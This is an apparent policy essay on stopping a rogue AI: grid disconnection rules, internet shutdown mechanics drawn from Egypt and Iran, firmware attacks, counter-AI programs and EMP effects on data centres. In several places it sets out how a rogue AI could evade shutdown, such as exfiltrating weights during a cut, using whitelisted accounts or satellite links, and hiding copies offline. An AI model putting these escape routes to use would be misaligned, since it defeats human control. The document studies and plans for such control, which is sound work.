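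The events also suggest that a government shouldn't disconnect all of a region's data centers at once. Power plants keep producing after the demand disappears, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In 2026 the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. PJM had no warning but coped without serious trouble. A planned cut could go more smoothly if grid operators reduced generation first and disconnected the sites in stages, although that would take time.

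### Rules for disconnecting large users

Some large sites already have to accept being cut off, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires utilities to have a procedure for curtailing customers connected to the high-voltage transmission network after December 31, 2025, and to install any necessary equipment before connecting them. Certain critical industrial and natural gas sites are exempt.

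The procedure is for firm load shed, when the grid is so short of electricity that its operator orders utilities to cut customers off. It doesn't cover a rogue system when power is plentiful. The requirement also leaves out older sites and those on local distribution lines, and it covers only electricity from the grid. Another part of the law lets the grid operator direct large customers during a shortage either to use less power or to start their own generators. Starting the generators reduces demand on the grid but keeps the servers running.

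The law also creates a voluntary program that pays large users to reduce demand when given at least 24 hours' notice. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that notice is essential for data centers with sensitive equipment worth billions. A rogue system with access to the operator's messages would also see the notice.

The Texas law requires large new customers to tell their utility about their backup generators, and the utility must pass the information to the grid operator. This could help in an AI emergency, because anyone planning a shutdown would want to know about those generators.

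A contract can give a utility similar powers. Georgia Power can reduce the supply to a planned OpenAI campus by up to 1,000 of its 3,200 megawatts when demand is high, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností*. The maximum reduction would still leave 2,200 megawatts, and OpenAI could choose what to keep running.

Federal regulators are mostly trying to keep data centers connected. After the July event, they want the sites to ride through small disturbances without switching to backup power. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's filings include ride-through rules and a registry of sites that use 50 megawatts or more (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads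 at FERC*). NERC's draft rules would also register the owners and operators of data centers of that size that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.

Registers like these would give officials someone to call at the largest sites. They would miss many places where a rogue system could run, since 50 megawatts can power several thousand eight-chip servers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the rules that five other regional grid operators have proposed for large users. The proposals are about sharing scarce power and its costs, and they differ on when an operator may curtail a site. A shutdown plan would have to fit each region's rules.

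### A test from first alarm to last server

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. A California expert panel has since gone a little further by calling for developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which could give investigators an earlier start.

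But a developer could pass that test and still be unable to stop the agent in the Brown example, which runs on someone else's servers. A better test would run a harmless stand-in agent on rented machines in an ordinary colocation building and have it contact a few volunteer organizations through a chain of relays. Investigators would get only the volunteers' logs and have to find the machines, obtain any approval they needed, and stop them. Another team could make the test harder by moving the agent to new machines every day.

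Testers should time each stage separately. A shutdown succeeds only if

*tracing + approval + disconnection + backup runtime < time the agent needs to escape*

If tracing takes 48 hours, approval 12, cutting grid power one and running the generators dry another 48 (all invented figures), the whole process takes 109 hours, or 61 if staff also switch off the backup power. The Hugging Face agents needed under 13 hours to take over several clusters, so on these figures tracing alone would take too long, even if the power could then be cut instantly.

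Cutting the power needs a separate trial at a working data center, with its customers' consent. The utility would cut the grid feed without warning the staff on duty, and observers would record which servers stayed on and how long the staff took to shut down the backup supply. Sites with their own gas turbines need the same trial, because a grid cut may not affect them. If cutting the power took minutes but finding the machines took days, governments would do better to spend money on customer records and investigators than on new breakers.

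## Can machines be cut off or disabled over the network?

A network cut can isolate machines that nobody has traced. If a government disconnected a whole region, every copy of a rogue system there would lose contact with the outside. Damaging machines through the network, or sending out programs to hunt the system, could also reach untraced machines. But the internet can't be switched off from one central point. It consists of tens of thousands of networks that carry each other's traffic by agreement, and shutting it down means stopping a great many of them together.

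### Routes

Engineers call each of these networks an autonomous system. Each belongs to one organization, such as a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. Routers, the machines that direct traffic, use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to find paths between the networks. A network's routers announce to their neighbors which blocks of addresses they can reach. The neighbors pass the announcement along, and routers farther away choose a path from the announcements they receive. If an operator withdraws an announcement, the rest of the internet soon has no path to those addresses, even though the machines there are still running.

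A small group of backbone companies, the Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet through free agreements with one another. Vermeer writes that if all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. He thinks this may be feasible for a time, but a government would need to control almost all of these companies simultaneously, and most are probably outside the United States. If only the American companies complied, they might isolate the United States and leave everyone else connected. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it. A capable rogue system might also set up its own routes through smaller networks and machines it already controlled.

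Some networks check each other's announcements with digital certificates, which depend on only five regional registries. Few networks use the full scheme, which limits how far the registries could act as a central switch. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of providers that had joined a routing-security initiative, in which only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version of the full scheme.

### Names

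The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address that routers need. Most computers leave the lookup to a server called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server to learn which organization handles names ending in .com, then queries that organization's servers about the site.

Twelve organizations run the DNS root servers, under 13 names. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks DNS might be an easier target than BGP for a US government that had to act quickly. But each name covers many machines in different places, and a shutdown would have to reach all of them. There were 2,003 on August 11, 2026, according to Make Tech Easier (2026). Resolvers also store answers for a while, and many administrators keep their own copy of the root file.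 Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day.

An accident in Germany provided a small-scale test. On May 5, 2026, the organization that runs the .de domain began publishing invalid digital signatures for its records, and resolvers that check signatures had to reject them. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes what happened at Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest public resolvers. Failures climbed over three hours as stored answers expired, though the resolver limited them by continuing to give out many answers past their expiry date. Less than three hours after the trouble began, Cloudflare's engineers turned off signature checking for .de, which ended the failures for its users about an hour before the German registry fixed the fault.

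Shutting down the root would be harder to work around than the German failure, because the German servers still supplied correct addresses, though with bad signatures. Even so, thousands of engineers are skilled at and used to repairing DNS failures quickly, and they would probably start repairing a deliberate one unless somebody persuaded them not to.

A rogue system may not need DNS. People use names because numerical addresses are hard to remember, but a program can store the addresses of the machines it contacts.

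### Buildings and cables

Networks swap traffic at internet exchange points, buildings where companies physically connect their equipment. Submarine cables carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents. Vermeer counts over 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned cables.

A handful of exchanges, in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. He also cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. That figure is a poor guide to what closing those data centers would do now. It is ten years old, and it was doubtful to begin with because nobody measures all internet traffic and much of it never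 leaves the country where it starts.

Disconnecting the public exchanges would disrupt most internet traffic but not stop all of it. Large companies have private links to each other, and some own undersea cables, so their traffic bypasses the exchanges. Satellites and networks within each country would also keep working. Vermeer concludes that physically disconnecting the whole internet in time to stop a rogue AI would be impossible. Even disconnecting the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and the remaining traffic would probably move more slowly over other routes.

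Places with few connections are much easier to cut off. When a fiber broke near Saint Lucia in June 2026, the Caribbean island's internet traffic fell by about 60 percent for most of a day (Ohlsen, 2026, *Natural disasters and government interference*).

### When governments have switched off a country

Egypt's government ordered an internet shutdown on January 27, 2011, during mass protests. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from routing records in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. Of the 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses visible that evening, about 2,500 disappeared within 20 minutes, and an hour later only 176 were left. Scientific American reported that five large providers had shut down about three minutes apart, as if someone were phoning each in turn.

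Egypt was easy to disconnect because a few companies handled its foreign traffic, and most or all of its submarine cables led to one exchange building owned by the state-controlled telecom company. The government still left one provider connected for four days, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and several banks.

In January 2026, Iran shut down internet access by filtering traffic at its borders, as Madory (2026) explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*. Withdrawing its routes would have cut off everyone, as in Egypt, whereas a filter let the government choose who stayed online. On the afternoon of January 8, Iran's networks did withdraw almost all their routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. The main cut came nearly five hours later, although most routes for the older addresses, which carried nearly all the traffic, stayed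 up. Belson (2026), in *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*, found that traffic fell by almost 90 percent in half an hour and was effectively zero after another hour and three-quarters.

That shutdown eased in late January. A second one began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 88 days. Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic at well under 1 percent of its earlier level. The authorities quietly reserved full access for elites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026).

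Governments also impose shutdowns for much smaller reasons, such as stopping cheating in national exams. Ohlsen counted ten of these shutdowns in Sudan and three in Iraq between April and June 2026. The Sudanese ones lasted about three and a half hours each and ended on schedule.

A government can disconnect a country quickly if it already controls the country's international internet connections. In about 2012, Iran began building a national network that could run without the outside world. The United States has no such network and many more independent carriers, so it would have to arrange a disconnection with each carrier separately. No government has yet tried to cut off a system that was working to stay connected.

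A rogue system might copy itself abroad while a network shutdown was taking effect. In the half hour it took Iranian traffic to drop by 90 percent, a copy with a working link of 10 gigabits per second could have sent the 405-gigabyte weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model abroad five times. The route withdrawals that afternoon would have given it more than four hours' warning before the drop.

### What still gets through

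Neither country's traffic stopped completely. Withdrawing a network's routes prevents outsiders from reaching it, but some machines inside can still send data out. During the Egyptian shutdown, computers infected with Conficker, a worm that spreads by trying addresses at random, kept sending probes abroad. Dainotti and colleagues detected these probes with a "network telescope", a large block of unused addresses that should receive no ordinary traffic.

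Iran's filters were tighter, but Belson still saw some traffic on January 9, less than 0.01 percent of the earlier peak. Some of it presumably came from people with official permission. A rogue system could get through the same way if it stole one of their accounts or broke into a machine whose traffic the filter allowed. Starlink's satellite service had also been working in Iran for more than three years without a license, and Madory reports that the government could jam it only in some urban areas.

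How much the remaining bandwidth helps a rogue system depends on what it needs to send. Suppose a country normally exchanges 1 terabit per second with the rest of the world (an invented figure) and a cut leaves one ten-thousandth of that, or 100 megabits per second. If a rogue system could use all of it, sending the Llama weights would take nine hours. A single satellite terminal uploading at 20 megabits per second would take about 45 hours. But 100 megabits per second could also carry 12,500 one-kilobyte messages every second. OpenAI's agents coordinated in 2026 by leaving each other written notes, which need far less bandwidth than that. A cut on the Iranian scale could slow the spread of new copies considerably but barely affect coordination between copies that still had a connection.

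A border cut does even less to stop a rogue system that is already in the country. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) lists the services that Iran approved for its national network, including banks, shops, news outlets and some health and education sites. That network also suffered long disruptions, but the government keeps it running to limit the damage of a shutdown. A rogue system could keep spreading through it. Stopping that would mean cutting connections within cities and between companies too, which would do far more damage than closing the border.

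### Damaging machines from a distance

Remote firmware damage would disable the machines themselves. Two attacks on communications equipment give some idea of the results.

Between October 25 and 27, 2023, hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers in the United States permanently stopped working. All belonged to customers of one internet provider. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), by the telecom company Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, reports that 49 percent of the provider's modems disappeared from public scans in those three days. Resetting the routers didn't help, and the provider had to replace them. IT Brew (2024) puts the total at over 600,000. Lumen's team later revised its report to say "hundreds of thousands" and to name one manufacturer's routers as the main ones affected. Some of the other missing devices may have disappeared from the scans because of the provider's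 efforts to limit the damage.

The other attack disabled satellite modems in Europe in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, but did not damage the satellite itself. At least 27,000 devices lost their connection to Viasat's KA-SAT network, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an account by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center on cyber conflict. In Germany, the operator Enercon lost contact with 5,800 wind turbines for weeks.

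Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* explains that the attack overwrote important data in the modems' memory but damaged no components, and that a factory reset would restore them. The company still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the fastest way to reconnect customers, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*. So for an emergency shutdown, permanent damage may matter less than whether someone has to visit each machine to get it working again.

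Servers would be harder to disable than the devices in either attack, which were similar and connected in large numbers to one company's network. The servers a rogue system might use come from many manufacturers, run different versions of low-level software, and belong to owners who manage them separately, so a method that disabled one kind might not work on another. Many servers also keep a spare copy of their low-level software and have a separate processor that can reinstall it.

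If a rogue system's copies were spread evenly over ten kinds of server and a government disabled three of those kinds, the system would lose 30 percent of its copies. If it could find enough other machines and double its number of copies each day, it would make up the loss in about 12 hours. The weights on the damaged servers' disks would also survive, though somebody would have to move the disks or repair the servers before the weights could be used.

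Nvidia makes most AI chips, so they vary less than the servers around them. A flaw in one popular chip might therefore affect a large share of the machines that can run a big AI system. But a government that wanted to use the flaw later would have to hide it from the manufacturer, which would otherwise fix it. Nvidia's objection to kill switches applies here too, since any criminal, foreign government or rogue system that found the flaw could use it first.

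### Programs sent to fight the rogue system

Vermeer also considers "tool AI", meaning narrow AI programs with little or no freedom to choose their own goals. These programs would spread from machine to machine, as the rogue system does, and work against it on those machines.

Vermeer calls one version "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue system. They would have to change themselves fast enough to survive its attempts to delete them. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the rogue system might find and use it first. Even if they worked perfectly, vermin that took half the processing power of every machine would only halve the rogue system's speed,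 and they would slow everyone else's programs too.

The other version, "hunter/killer AI", would try to eradicate the rogue system by finding and deleting its copies, which neither vermin nor a network cut aims to do. Governments could give it whole data centers, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power. But a hunter independent enough to win could become a second rogue system, with advanced hacking skills and those data centers to run on.

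In 2003, a much simpler program, a worm called Welchia, caused this kind of trouble. It broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw both worms exploited. Its traffic overloaded networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but that didn't prevent the damage it caused before then.

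A tool AI hunting a rogue system needs the network that a shutdown would remove. Vermeer suggests using tool AI first and then cutting the internet to hold back whatever survives, but the rogue system could keep spreading during the hunt. If the internet were cut first, the tool AI couldn't reach most of the machines unless people kept some links open for it, and the rogue system might use those links too.

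### Cleaning up before the network returns

Cutting the network leaves the disconnected copies running. An agent whose model is on a distant server would stop making decisions, because its harness could no longer reach the model. An agent with its harness and model on the same machine could keep working on anything it could still reach. This second case is a gap in Nguyen's argument, reported by USA Today, that shutting down the whole internet would certainly stop a rogue agent.

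Cutting infected computers off from the network may contain them only until the connection returns. Some computers in Egypt belonged to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that take orders from a controller. Dainotti and colleagues found that these computers apparently lost touch with their controller during the country's five-day shutdown, while the rest of the botnet began a large coordinated scan of the internet. The Egyptian machines were still part of the botnet when the country came back online, and they joined the scan.

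Cutting the network is useful mainly because it gives people time to clean machines, and the cleaning has to be very thorough. Suppose 10,000 copies exist when the network goes down, and the number of survivors doubles every day once it returns.

| Share of copies removed | Copies left | Days until there are 10,000 again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | about 3 |
| 99% | 100 | about 7 |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 10 |
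| 99.99% | 1 | about 13 |

Each tenfold reduction in the number of surviving copies delays the second spread by only about three more days. These figures are invented, and the second spread could be slower, for example if companies had fixed the flaws that let the system in. But if any copies survive and the flaws remain, the cut only postpones the problem.

The people cleaning the machines would also have no internet. They would have to agree on what to look for, distribute the tools by hand or over separate networks, and get access to machines whose owners might demand a warrant. The network would have to stay off until they finished. Iran stayed mostly offline for 88 days, at great cost to its economy, and it was not trying to inspect every server in the country.

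Researchers could answer many of the open questions without shutting down anyone's internet. They could put a group of harmless stand-in agents on an isolated network, give them a task that requires copying and coordination, and then remove DNS, most of the routes, and finally all but a ten-thousandth of the capacity. If the agents coordinated almost as well at the last stage as at the first, a cut that left even that little capacity would be of little use. Researchers could also use a network telescope during the scheduled internet shutdowns for exams in Iraq and Sudan to measure how much malicious traffic still escapes each time, and how quickly infected machines reconnect to their controllers.

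Cleanup needs a separate rehearsal. Smith and colleagues had participants advise on a response to rogue AI agents. In a harder exercise, teams in several cities would have to find and erase test files on a few thousand volunteered machines without using the internet. If they needed a month to remove 99 percent of the files, a government would have to keep the network off for a month to gain about a week.

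## What an electromagnetic pulse does to computers

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could reach every computer in a region at once, regardless of its software or owner. By comparison, a network cut leaves machines running, and remote firmware damage usually works on one kind of machine at a time. Physicists understand the pulse fairly well, but its effect on a server inside a building is much harder to predict because the evidence comes mainly from a few nuclear tests in 1962, laboratory tests on office computers and grid equipment, and computer models.

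### The three parts of the pulse

Engineers divide a HEMP into three parts by arrival time. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) gives the field strengths below for the worst-hit place on the ground. Horton works at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization that electric utilities support.

| Part | Time after the explosion | Field | What it threatens |
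|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | First microsecond | 50,000 volts per meter | Electronics; insulators on power lines |
| E2 | About a microsecond to a second | 100 volts per meter | Much the same equipment as nearby lightning |
| E3 | About a second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Long power lines and their transformers |

E3 is around a million times weaker than E1, but it lasts long enough to drive a current through very long wires. At 30 volts per kilometer, a 200-kilometer power line would pick up 6,000 volts, while a 100-meter cable in a data center would pick up 3 volts. E3 therefore threatens the electricity supply much more than the servers. Vermeer considers a HEMP attack that would rely on E1 alone and treats E3 mainly as a source of collateral harm.

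### How E1 forms

Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, explain the process in detail. They wrote the report at the engineering company Metatech for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In outline:

1. The explosion gives off gamma rays, which are like X-rays but more energetic. They carry only about 0.1 percent of its energy and spread out in a thin shell at the speed of light.
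2. Nothing stops them in space. Between about 40 and 20 kilometers above the ground, the air becomes thick enough for them to hit molecules and knock electrons loose, mostly in the direction the rays were traveling.
3. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons sideways. Electric charges that change direction give off radio waves, as they do in a transmitting antenna.
4. The radio waves and the remaining gamma rays travel down together at the same speed, so each layer of air strengthens the pulse from the layers above.
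5. Eventually the air absorbs the gamma rays, and the pulse continues to the ground as an ordinary, though very strong, radio wave.

No nuclear radiation from the explosion reaches the ground, and E1 is generally harmless to people.

The pulse carries little energy. Savage and colleagues calculate that the E1 from a 500-kiloton weapon would total about 1,460 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in 53 days, spread over nearly 3 million square kilometers. A square meter at the worst-hit spot would receive about 0.11 joules. A 10-kilowatt FM radio station a mile away takes about three minutes to deliver that much, but E1 delivers it in a few tens of nanoseconds, which leaves almost no time for heat to spread out of a microscopic transistor.

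### Why the field levels off

Exploding a larger weapon doesn't make E1 much stronger, because the gamma rays that create the field also limit it. Each electron they knock loose goes on to free about 30,000 slower ones, and these make the air conduct electricity. A current then flows through the air against the field and drains it. The field stops growing when the two currents are equal:

*J = σ × E*, so *E = J / σ*

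Here *J* is the current from the bent electrons, *σ* (sigma) is the conductivity of the air, and *E* is the field. More gamma rays increase both *J* and *σ*, so *E* changes little.

*The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (Hartnett, 2024) provides public software for a simple model from the 1960s that includes both currents. The model makes crude assumptions, such as that all the fast electrons have the same energy and start in the same direction, but its results broadly agree with those of other simulations.

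Nuclear weapons vary more than a thousandfold in yield, from a few kilotons to tens of megatons, but according to Savage and colleagues, the strongest E1 fields from all known weapons may differ only about tenfold. An international engineering standard uses 50,000 volts per meter as its worst case, though newer models of how air conducts tend to give somewhat higher fields.

### How much ground one explosion covers

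E1 reaches every place that has a direct line of sight to the explosion. For an explosion at height *h*, the distance along the ground to the edge of that area is

*d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))*

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers, and the angle is in radians. An explosion at 100 kilometers reaches out to about 1,100 kilometers, and one at 400 kilometers reaches out to about 2,200. The larger circle covers about 15 million square kilometers, nearly twice the area of the contiguous United States. For the 100-kilometer explosion, the pulse gets to the edge in less than four milliseconds, so no system inside the circle could copy itself out after the explosion.

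Most of the exposed area gets a weak field. In a sample calculation for an explosion at 75 kilometers, Savage and colleagues found that the average field was about 10 percent of the peak. Vermeer estimates from a figure in their report that only about 100,000 square kilometers would receive more than 75 percent of the peak. That is about 3 percent of the area exposed by an explosion at that height.

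Vermeer's counts of explosions follow from that estimate. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, which at 100,000 square kilometers per explosion would take 80 explosions. He gives a range of 50 to 100. The world has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take 150 explosions and covering all of it would take 1,500. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, let the United States and Russia deploy 1,550 strategic warheads each.

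These figures are probably too low for full coverage. In the northern hemisphere, the strongly affected area is a crescent, mostly south of the point beneath the explosion. A little north of that point is a spot with almost no field, where the gamma rays travel along the Earth's magnetic field and the electrons barely bend. Neighboring crescents would have to overlap or leave gaps. Each explosion also leaves the upper air ionized, and Vermeer says nobody knows how long the air would need to recover before the next one.

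Vermeer's warhead counts assume that only fields above 75 percent of the peak are strong enough to stop a server. If a tenth of the peak were enough, a handful of explosions might cover the United States. The number of warheads needed therefore depends mostly on how strong a field a server can withstand, which nobody has established.

### From a field to a broken part

A field strength is a voltage per unit of distance, so the simplest estimate multiplies the field by the length of the conductor. At the peak, a 1-centimeter wire could pick up

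*50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts*

Computer circuits run on a few volts at most, but a building weakens the field before it reaches them. Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and *D* decibels divide the field by 10^(*D*/20). Vermeer cites government guidance that a building with metal siding and no windows provides 20 decibels, which reduces the field tenfold. The wire would then pick up 50 volts. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, though still a significant amount.

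| Voltage on a 1-centimeter wire | At the peak field | At a tenth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 500 volts | 50 volts |
| Inside a building with 20 decibels of shielding | 50 volts | 5 volts |

This multiplication assumes that the wire lies parallel to the field, because only the part of the field along the wire contributes to the voltage. For long cables it greatly overestimates the voltage, because the signal weakens as it travels along the cable. Savage and colleagues calculated that a 100-meter overhead power line would pick up 2,000 to 6,000 volts on average, depending on the height of the explosion, while a line ten times as long would pick up only 3,000 to 7,000. A 100-meter control cable lying on the ground would pick up 380 to 780 volts on average, but a sizable fraction of such cables would pick up thousands.

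To find out what such voltages do, Metatech tested power-system equipment and an ordinary office computer for a commission that Congress had set up to study EMP. Its engineers sent a very short pulse into one socket of a working device, checked whether the device still worked, then raised the voltage and tried again. The results for the computer and a small network switch were mixed:

- The switch stopped working at 2,000 to 2,500 volts. All eight of its sockets failed, although the pulse had entered through only one, and turning the power off and on again restored them.
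- The computer's network connections stopped at 4,500 to 5,000 volts and worked again after a restart.
- Its serial port, an older type of data socket, broke permanently at 750 volts.
- Its power plug and telephone modem survived 8,000 volts.

All of these voltages are well above the 50 volts that a 1-centimeter wire might pick up in a metal-clad building. A long cable, particularly one that runs outdoors, is a greater danger than the wiring inside the machine.

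The engineers tested one socket at a time, but a real pulse would hit every cable at once. The computer they tested also dates from the early 2000s. Newer chips run at lower voltages and have smaller parts, which should make them more fragile. But manufacturers also protect modern electronics against static electricity, which Vermeer expects to provide some protection against E1, though how much would vary widely.

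Savage and colleagues distinguish upset, which a restart can fix, from damage, which needs a repair. The difference is crucial for stopping a rogue system because a data center with working power could restart upset servers in minutes. Operators often set machines to restart automatically, so perhaps no one would need to be there. In the office tests, the network equipment was only upset.

Running machines are more vulnerable than machines that are off. The pulse can open a path through a chip that normally stays closed, and the machine's own power supply then burns out the chip. Savage and colleagues therefore think it would be sensible to turn equipment off and unplug long cables if a pulse were about to arrive. A rogue system with some warning could turn off the machines holding its spare copies. Model weights on an unplugged disk in a cupboard would probably survive even without warning.

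### What happened in 1962

The only direct experience of E1 comes from a few American and Soviet tests in 1962. On July 9 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test named Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, some street lights went out, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, and a microwave telephone link failed.

Engineers who later tried to explain the street light failures estimated that a string of lights would fail at about 14 amperes, roughly twice its normal current, and calculated that E1 could have driven 140 amperes through it. Most of Hawaii's equipment kept working, but Hawaii was far from the strongest field, and its electronics used vacuum tubes and heavy mechanical switches that were much tougher than modern chips.

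The explosion also left a belt of energetic electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. These electrons, not E1, disabled at least half a dozen satellites over the following months. A campaign of 150 explosions would presumably do far more damage.

The Soviet tests took place over land, in Kazakhstan, and are more relevant. In 1994 the Russian scientist Vladimir Loborev listed the failures. An overhead communication line failed, as did a buried one more than 600 kilometers from the point below the explosion. Insulators broke on a power line, and some of the wires fell. Diesel generators also failed. Savage and colleagues think that the later parts of the pulse contributed to the failures on the communication lines and that E1 caused the rest.

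Neither country had anything like a modern data center to expose. The failures involved long lines, antennas and power equipment, which fits the theory that most of the energy enters through cables. The failure of diesel generators also suggests that data centers' backup power may be vulnerable.

### What protects a data center

A solid metal wall stops nearly all of E1. At 10 megahertz, a typical frequency in the pulse, every 0.03 millimeters of aluminum cuts the field to about 37 percent of its previous strength. The pulse gets into a metal building through doors, seams, air vents, and the holes where cables enter. A data center needs a lot of air and electricity, so its vents and cable openings are large. Each server's metal case provides a second, leaky shield.

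Fiber-optic links help protect computers from a pulse because they carry light, and a fiber cable without metal parts can't conduct a voltage into the building. Large AI data centers use fiber for most connections between distant racks, but they still use copper for power and for many short links.

Surge protectors on the copper cables can divert a sudden high voltage to the ground. In one of Metatech's tests, a protector on a grid relay cut off most of the pulse while it was still arriving. But owners usually buy surge protectors for lightning, which rises much more slowly than E1. Because nobody knew how the protectors that substations use would respond to a high-altitude pulse, Llanes, Halligan and colleagues tested them in *Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Transient Voltage Surge Suppressors* (2020).

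Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* finds that many operators have left EMP out of their risk assessments and taken no protective measures. WBDG, an American guide to building design, recommends shielding and other measures for facilities that support defense missions. A pulse would be among the least likely to stop a rogue system if the system ran in a facility protected this way.

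The equipment around the servers is probably easier to damage than the servers. The grid connection is a long outdoor conductor. Chillers and cooling towers often stand on the roof or in the yard, and long cables connect their pumps, valves and temperature sensors to small industrial computers. Metatech tested two controllers of this general type and found them poorly protected, with plastic cases that gave no shielding. On one, an output lost accuracy as the voltage rose and failed at 1,000 volts. On the other, a longer pulse destroyed the outputs at 600 volts.

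The pulse might stop a data center by breaking its cooling, which would make the chips shut off undamaged. Technicians could restart the servers by running the pumps by hand or, if they had spares, replacing the controllers. That could take hours or weeks. People could use the time to remove a rogue system's copies if they could get to the site first.

A single copy of a rogue system may be more exposed to a pulse in an ordinary office than in a large data center. A wooden building provides little shielding, and an office may have long copper network cables and no surge protection. This slightly favors using a pulse, because investigators would have the most trouble finding these scattered machines. But a system that depended on thousands of chips in a metal-clad building would lose less of its capacity.

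Nobody seems to have published a pulse test of a modern AI server or a whole data center. The U.S. Department of Energy (2023) says owners of critical infrastructure can assess E1 by combining computer models with equipment tests. A data center company could do the same fairly cheaply by putting one rack of running AI servers in a pulse simulator, with its usual cables attached, and recording the field strength at which each server restarted or broke. During the Cold War, engineers built many simulators large enough for aircraft and missiles, though Savage and colleagues report that a number of them have closed.

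### Whether the grid would fail instead

If most servers survived E1, the pulse might still stop them by taking down the grid. Estimates of the damage to the grid have differed for decades, as the earlier studies listed by Savage and colleagues show. Researchers in an Oak Ridge program that ended in 1992 expected some local outages. A 1993 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that several explosions could cause major outages, and a 2002 Metatech study found that regional outages were possible.

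The most detailed industry study, EPRI (2019), took three years and included extensive laboratory tests and analysis of explosion scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could seriously disrupt the transmission system, but that damage to critical substation equipment is unlikely to cause long, nationwide blackouts. Power Magazine adds that the pulse could cause voltage to collapse across a region.

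Horton warned EPRI Journal readers not to conclude that the problem was solved. The study covered only the high-voltage transmission system, and a real pulse would also hit power stations, local lines, gas supplies and telecommunications.

A military-led group at the US Air Force's Air University is much more pessimistic. Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2018), in *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report*, write that most experts expect a grid disabled by an EMP to stay down for weeks to months. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (2019) argued that EPRI's tests had underestimated the failure rate of the grid's protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment. It also objected that EPRI had assumed explosions in places that would not produce the strongest fields. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) carried the group's warning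 that policymakers who relied on EPRI's conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Utilities support EPRI and would have to install much of the protection, while the task force exists to press for action. More testing could settle the disagreement over the relay test. How failures would spread is harder to settle, because it depends on thousands of devices failing in combination.

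Recent research hasn't settled how much damage a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would do to a power grid. In *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023), May, Barnes and colleagues ran 700 simulations on an invented grid with 7,173 connection points. They varied the initial damage because nobody knows how much a HEMP would cause. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) describes software that Sandia, Los Alamos and other institutions are building to simulate an attack on a large grid, and says the extent of the American grid's vulnerability is "not well known".

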